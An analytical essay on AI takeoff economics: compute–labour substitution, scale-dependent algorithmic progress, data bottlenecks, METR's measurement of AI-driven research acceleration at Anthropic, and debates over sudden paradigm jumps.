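Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a laboratory minimises its costs, the amount of research compute it buys per researcher depends on the price of compute relative to wages, and σ measures how strongly. For example, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a σ of 2.58 means compute per researcher rises sixfold.

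Whitfill and Wu's data cover 27 firm-years between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each laboratory probably used. Nobody publishes research compute by year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

In the baseline version, the input to research is raw compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought much more of it per researcher. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

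In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Because training runs grew quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

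The baseline estimate rests on better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed it enormously, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The second estimate has a worse problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the regression cannot measure its effect. Training compute on one side of the equation also explains research compute on the other side by construction, which leaves only staff numbers to determine σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

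Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves experiment compute out of his model but accepts that it could strongly complement labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes ways to find out. Ideally, a laboratory would give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. The easiest substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

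Such a survey would have to be very precise. By the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.38-fold if σ is 0.71 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1, a difference of about 2%. Yet a σ of 0.71 implies a ceiling of less than six times today's pace, while a σ of 1 implies no ceiling.

### When training runs stop growing so fast

Diminishing returns to pretraining matter for the second version of the model because they discourage larger training runs. Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows 2.5-fold a year. If its largest run grows at the same rate, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays constant. If the largest run grows only 1.5-fold a year, that number rises by two-thirds a year and more than quadruples in three years. Diminishing returns would therefore ease the bottleneck, provided they did not also deter the investors who pay for research compute.

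This relief depends on research compute continuing to grow, which it hardly does in a software-only explosion. Better algorithms don't help either, because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the frontier run equally. A developer could then run more near-frontier experiments only by making its frontier runs smaller or taking chips from other work.

σ would also be easier to estimate if the largest training run stayed the same size for a few years. The number of near-frontier experiments would then be proportional to research compute, so the two versions of the model would become the same.

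Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. For a decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred H100 chips is small next to GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and it may be just large enough to show which ideas will work at the frontier.

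### Algorithms that improve with scale

Josephson's argument relies on the fact that some algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. In his hypothetical figures, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a laboratory adopts the design early and then scales up, the advantage grows without any further discovery. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to research would therefore overestimate how fast software improves when compute is fixed.

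Real estimates are rougher, but they also show gains that rise with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts that each find this pattern, one with a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

The effect follows from the shape of scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls as C^−a under an old design and as C^−b under a new one, where C is training compute. The factor by which the new design saves compute is then proportional to

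C^(1 − a/b)

If b is 25% larger than a, this exponent is 0.2, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by about 1.6.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the sources of past gains in efficiency. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the combined model was only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older network design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

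They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had compared published models and estimated the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold, or a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years.

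By combining these results and projecting them to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and adopting Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and data contributes 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is unstable, since the version they presented at the ICML conference gave 6,930, but the share due to scale was nearly the same.

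The projection extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 29 million weights. It also treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, so the true share due to scale may be even higher. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* says that many comparisons understate the gain from mixture-of-experts, because each design needs its own balance between tokens and active weights to perform at its best.

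Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion by sorting published innovations into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. On a smaller version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, three innovations that help at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Josephson puts the gains from compute-dependent innovations at 10- to 50-fold or more. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson takes this as proof that algorithms can partly replace compute, but notes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at scale.

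If much of software progress came from scaling up, Davidson's historical argument about near-frontier experiments is somewhat weaker. Measured efficiency could have kept rising even as research became harder, because larger runs gained more from earlier inventions.

If software progress depends partly on compute growth, takeoff models shouldn't treat the two as independent. For example, if physical compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, together they close a gap of four orders of magnitude in 3.4 years. If compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year and software is unaffected, closing the gap takes 4.6 years. If half of software's logarithmic growth depends on compute growth and slows in proportion, it takes 5.2 years.

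### How companies measure their progress

The consequences could be more serious for a software-only explosion, since compute growth is close to zero. Forethought calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer. If software improves half as fast at constant compute, estimates of r should be halved, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95. Forethought acknowledged in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

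In a November 2026 post, Davidson accepts the objection but argues that the correction is small, because of how AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, and concludes that its algorithms have become about 3.3 times more efficient. To find the gain at constant compute, it should instead use the new algorithms to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

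Davidson warns that these numbers are made up. If they were right, the correction would lower the gain by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would cut an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

His case is stronger if companies make the comparison every few months, as he believes they do. Once a company has adopted mixture-of-experts, the design is part of the baseline for the next comparison, so later growth in its advantage no longer counts as new algorithmic progress. Only growth in compute between comparisons can inflate the result. With comparisons every four months instead of every year, the inflation in Davidson's example shrinks from about a quarter to about a tenth, and r falls from 1.2 to roughly 1.1.

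This defence works for estimates based on companies' own measurements, but it is much weaker for estimates that compare published models many years apart, like the 22,000-fold figure. Davidson asks companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous model's scale, which would replace his guess about their methods with a measurement.

Forethought adds in its notes that scale dependence could favour an explosion. Each increase in compute may open up a set of useful algorithms that nobody could have noticed at smaller scales. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many algorithms might be found that are invisible at 10²⁷. On this view, a pretraining slowdown would delay new ideas, and the past is a poor guide to how rich the next set will be.

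Reinforcement learning (RL) may also depend on the scale of the base model. A model learns from rewarded successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and several studies find that small models level off at a much lower ability than larger models trained for longer. Forethought thinks this dependence is likely, though no one has measured it cleanly. If it is strong, developers who use RL instead of larger pretraining runs will see the gains from RL shrink too when base models stop growing.

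### Better data or better models

Gundlach and Josephson judged algorithms mainly by how well a model predicts a fixed set of text, which largely leaves out improvements in the training data. Patel and Han (2026) measured improvements in both algorithms and data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare losses because the training text varied, so they tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

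At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. These improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, pretraining became about 44 times more efficient over the six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. Model design alone doubled efficiency only about every three years. This agrees with the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which credits changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 with the transformer plus perhaps another factor of ten.

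Most of the gain from data must have come from better quality. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses only about six billion tokens by Hoffmann's proportions, and even the 2019 collection had about nine billion, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on far more of the web and filtered it better. The 2025 collection used a classifier trained to recognise text that improves a model.

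Small experiments may understate the value of model design and overstate the value of filtering data. The largest training runs of 2026 used about 100 million times more compute than these experiments. Patel and Han think model design matters more at that scale than their figure suggests, because much of its value lies in making huge runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. Filtering may matter less because a large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm, whereas a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text. A developer that filters too strictly must also show the model the same text many times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

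Better data can improve models without more compute, which is the kind of progress a software-only explosion needs. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make much of this progress by trial and error, training models on different data mixtures and keeping what works. They also warn that these gains could run out, since "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much".

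### The supply of data

Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Progress would then depend more on human experts, synthetic data and RL environments (simulated workplaces or problems in which a program scores the model's attempts).

Synthetic data works well for mathematics and programming, where a model can generate many problems and solutions and the developer can keep only those that pass an automatic check. Developers also pay for data in areas where answers are harder to check. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

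However, spending more cannot quickly increase the supply of experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading laboratories, told the publication Transformer that his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". If a company tries to go faster, he said, "you'll just produce slop".

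Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks data will slow an explosion from the start. AI research requires skills that people learn through experience, such as choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous clusters, and much of that knowledge has not been recorded. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the work, Reed expects it would take months to gather enough recordings and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to stretch takeoff by several years.

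In its essay, Forethought agrees that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that a lack of examples of good research judgement could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But it argues that once that research is automated, an explosion in software progress would not need an exponentially growing supply of text. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

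Forethought expects data quality to become a problem once AI has to improve on the best human examples. It also expects what it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, not just the original paper. When AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and models will understand the new technique poorly because they need far more examples than people do. Models could write the missing material themselves, but they often learn less from synthetic text than from human text, and mixtures that keep some human data often beat purely synthetic ones.

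According to Forethought, these handicaps would slow an explosion but not stop it, and would be unlikely to more than double its length. For example, if two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, a handicap that makes each 50% longer stretches them to six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. In Jones's equation, a constant handicap lowers δ, the productivity of each researcher, but does not change r. The argument fails if the handicap grows with each step, because that raises β and lowers r. Forethought gives reasons to think it would not grow, but no measurements.

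The larger disagreement is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of data. Current language models train on five to six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person ever processes. Forethought expects automated researchers to close this gap, since human learning shows it is possible. It also expects a learning method developed on computer tasks to work elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same learning method to master chess and Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. A reader of Forethought's essay suggested that an explosion may be difficult or impossible until models learn about as efficiently as people, because judgement about a fast-moving research field depends on learning from few examples. If so, sample efficiency would have to improve by other means before the feedback loop could start.

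Even after a successful explosion, AI would lack experience of most jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation could record about 300 years of work in four months. Companies may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, but they could let a developer train a model for their use alone, and rivals would feel pressure to follow. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Davidson's median takeoff lasts three years, and Reed's several extra years would at least double it.

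## How strong the feedback loop has been measured to be

Most estimates of r come from years when AI did little of the research. In 2026, researchers began to estimate how much AI was speeding up its own development, first from published figures and later from one company's internal data.

### A threshold in index points

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, Whitfill and seven colleagues work out when progress in AI capability would keep accelerating even if human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It can be temporary, so it is a weaker condition than an explosion in which capability goes to infinity.

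The feedback loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of the three elasticities is above 1.

The parameter r measures how strongly research effort improves algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. To measure the link from algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among past models, each tenfold increase in effective compute goes with about 15 more index points, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase (one natural-log unit). With these figures, the loop sustains itself only if each additional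 index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers reported in the Mythos Preview system card that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a 12-fold rise, so they concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. They think the loop is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

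The threshold depends heavily on the other two links. The table below gives the threshold for the range of r from earlier estimates, including estimates that were halved to remove gains that depend on scale. The last column assumes that each increase in effective compute adds a third fewer index points.

| r | Rise in research effort needed per index point | The same, if returns to effective compute are a third lower |
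|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% | 38% |
| 1 | 15% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 11% | 16% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 12% |

A gain of 9% per index point is enough only at the highest value of r, and only if returns to pretraining have not fallen. Cunningham and colleagues treat those returns as constant because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But developers have disclosed little about the training compute of models released since 2024, so there is the least evidence for the years in which returns may have fallen.

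Epoch AI has estimated that software efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year, not threefold. That would put r at about 2.1 and the threshold at about 7%. But the estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. At 15 points for each tenfold increase, software would account for all of the index's recent growth of 14 or 15 points a year, and larger training runs would have contributed nothing.

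Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain in research effort without asking engineers. They treat AI labour as the compute used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. Estimates from 2023 of how far inference can replace training imply that each index point makes this compute 15% to 30% more valuable. Total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, so a 15% gain per point would require a company to spend between half and all of its research budget on AI workers. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on running AI is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Even a company that had replaced all its researchers would need compute for experiments. The 2023 figures predate reasoning models, though,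 and may understate what a more capable model adds.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a "growth spurt", in which early gains are rapid and then fade as the remaining work becomes harder to automate. Suppose two steps in building a model each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need almost no compute, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have low limits of their own. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its output. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, as in making models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures.

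### How much faster researchers say they work

The fourfold figure for Anthropic's engineers is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads it literally to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

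Other surveys give smaller numbers, and the results depend on how the question is worded. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but said AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People tend to use AI on tasks where it helps most, including some they would otherwise have skipped, so the speed-up on those tasks overstates the gain in useful output. On one version of the value question, workers estimated a multiple of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If the index rose 15 points between the first two dates, value grew by about 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% threshold.

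Records of output avoid some of the problems of surveys but have others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of individual researchers. His calculation assumes that the code is as good, line for line, as it was before 2025 and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

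### Naam's case for a weak loop

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By the calculation above, research effort in a loop that weak rises by 1.5% to 3% for each index point, a total speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Naam's estimate is therefore much closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it seems. Most of the difference would disappear if Anthropic's engineers had overstated their gains by as much as the survey of technical workers suggests.

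Naam also relies on the difference between benchmarks and real research. The AI 2027 scenario projected that leading models in July 2026 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours, 44 times as long as the 15-minute tasks on which OpenAI's agents reached that rate. He cites an Anthropic chart in which the company's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research and development tasks but complete none autonomously.

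These figures are good evidence that full automation was some way off, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because AI can speed up research long before it does any of it alone. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk from automated research was low, and in May METR (2026) criticised it for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Naam, who notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, asked for better data.

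### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Better data became available two months later. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published a report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, training compute by area, spending on AI agents, and staff numbers. It also conducted about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

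Few outsiders had expected a large effect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Todd had doubted that AI's help explained the jump at Mythos Preview. METR had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so faster progress would probably need a remarkable increase in other inputs.

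METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The twofold figure is a judgement, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which grew 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

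Anthropic's index works like Epoch AI's but covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio can depend heavily on where the break between the lines falls, as it did when Anthropic estimated the jump at Mythos Preview. By November the later slope was better established because there were several more models after the break, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October.

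The earlier slope may also be a poor baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a third higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.4. The confidence interval does not account for an unrepresentative baseline, or for an index made up mainly of tasks that are easy to check. METR also cites evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so the estimate could instead be too low.

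### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause and estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It calls this estimate very uncertain and says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

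Interviewees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

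Even at face value, the doubling would not clearly put the loop above the 15% threshold, because that would require the newer model to score less than about 4.5 index points above Mythos 5. Anthropic would gain that much in about two months at 1.9 times the earlier pace of 15 points a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's use different scales.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding matters most for models of takeoff, but METR has little confidence in it. Its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. METR saw pretraining data that could show whether returns at Anthropic had flattened, but readers of the public report cannot tell whether they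 had.

The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence. The investigation also took place shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access to their models, which it also uses in its research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

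### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public estimates rose in the months before the report. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and of 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models, not because of a disagreement about method. METR did dispute the August report, saying it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

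Anthropic also reported, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that a trend seen in a few months of ratings will continue through the work that is probably hardest to hand over to AI, and the chart Naam cites still showed no fully autonomous work.

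Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its official view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

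### From a faster index to r

Faster progress without faster growth in training compute is consistent with the software account of takeoff. It also implies that software progress sped up by more than the index did. Suppose larger training runs and better software had each supplied half of the earlier growth. If the contribution of training runs stayed the same while total growth rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, software's contribution rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. A developer whose software efficiency used to triple each year would now be improving it about 22-fold a year.

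We can't calculate r from that pace alone, because r also depends on how much research effort grew. On a steady trend, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If Anthropic's effective research effort, counting both people and AI, grew tenfold over the year, r would be about 1.3, and in the simplest models the loop could sustain itself once AI did all the research. If effort grew 30-fold, r would be about 0.9, and progress would slow once outside inputs stopped growing. Employees' reports of a 12-fold gain and the much lower estimates from other evidence differ so widely that either result is possible.

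Anthropic's hardware also kept growing throughout the period, so the measurement, like the public trends, cannot be used to test a software-only takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. Software gains then raise capability only while software is the smaller of the two. A company whose compute kept pace with its software would see rapid progress from better algorithms, but that progress would stop soon after its compute stopped growing.

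If takeoff begins while compute is still growing, the speed-up matters whatever the value of r. If all leading developers sustained 1.9 times the old pace, they would cross an effective-compute gap of four orders of magnitude in about 1.8 years instead of 3.4. This estimate assumes that the index tracks the abilities full automation needs, including those that no program can check. It also assumes that one company's recent pace represents the whole industry, and METR has published no comparable investigation of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

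Two figures from Anthropic would narrow the range of r more than another benchmark score would: the yearly gain in software efficiency at constant training compute, and the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. METR lists efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, and spending on AI agents over time, among the data it received, so Anthropic already has most of what it would need to publish both.

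## New paradigms and sudden jumps in capability

METR's measurements at Anthropic, like most of the takeoff models so far, describe progress within one paradigm, meaning one basic method of building AI. Developers currently pretrain a large transformer on human-made data and then improve it with reinforcement learning. If scaling this method cannot reach full automation, the rest of takeoff depends on someone finding another method, and progress may not follow the smooth curves in the takeoff models.

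### Why flatter returns could make progress jumpier

New chips arrive on a schedule that outsiders can follow, because factories and data centres take years to build. Ideas have no such schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted a years has an even chance of lasting another a. The chance that a successor arrives within t years is then

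P = t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. A simple rule based on that age gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. The rule ignores all other evidence, but a forecaster who depends on a new idea faces about that much uncertainty over when it will arrive.

Developers could also apply a new idea to hardware they already own. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and according to the post, developers spent most of that time scaling up. A laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could quickly give the method as much compute as it needed.

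Suppose that more pretraining stopped improving models for three years while training compute kept growing threefold a year. A method that restored the old returns could then use 27 times as much compute as before the stall. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule of 15 index points for each tenfold increase in compute. By that rule, the best score would rise by about 21 points in one step, more than it rose between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The date of full automation would hardly change, but the score would stay flat for three years and then rise almost vertically. The jump would be smaller if disappointed investors had cut spending during the stall.

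Astral Codex Ten expects steadier progress. If scaling hit a wall, it predicts a few months of confusion, after which progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. Past paradigms let scaling continue after an older method stopped improving with more compute, and labs already have proposals for the next one.

### Byrnes's argument, premise by premise

*Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), presents the most radical version of the view that AI capabilities advance in sudden jumps. "Foom" is an old name for a sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

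Byrnes starts from the premise that language models will never reach that level of capability, even with images, RL or supporting software developers. He does not defend this in the post and expects events to settle it soon. The progress of 2026 counts against him. But his test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, and models that still completed none of Anthropic's research autonomously are a long way from passing it.

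Byrnes next proposes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and nobody has found. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. He adds that the design has to fit in the genome, and that evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The same brain later invented farming, computers and rockets, which are unlike anything our ancestors did on the savannah.

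He also thinks the new paradigm would need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this means about 2 × 10²². Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks, which gives about 10²² FLOP, close to the first estimate. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is nearly 14 orders of magnitude higher. Six years of threefold software progress a year would remove about three of those. The remaining 11 would take another 23 years at the same pace, but if Byrnes is right, one discovery would remove them.

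Byrnes's last premise is that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. He reads AI 2027 as requiring millions. He argues that a system that does not begin by imitating people has to reach human understanding by itself, so any obstacle that could stop it on the way to superintelligence would already have stopped it from looking impressive. He therefore expects nearly all the difficult work to happen while the field is still obscure.

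Byrnes concludes from these premises that the new paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years, and perhaps within a single training run, even if AI did not help with the research. He expects companies to release nothing in between, since cheap training puts little pressure on them to earn revenue. He thinks the paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

Diminishing returns to pretraining support only the first premise. The main evidence for the other three is the cortex, which shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists. It is much weaker evidence about how many steps separate a poor copy of that algorithm from a good one.

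### Weaker versions first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an older argument about those steps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anyone builds the real one, and the worse version will already transform the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he therefore forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

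Christiano's argument does not depend on AI being built from language models. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt applied it to Byrnes's scenario. He expects developers to build an inefficient version of any new paradigm first, on a huge cluster, and perhaps to combine it with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet reaching today's systems took many years of research.

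Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the paradigm do impressive things but still holds it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests that efficiency could be this bottleneck. Early systems might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and he thinks closing that gap would take a while. If software efficiency tripled every year, as it has for language models, it would take a little over six years.

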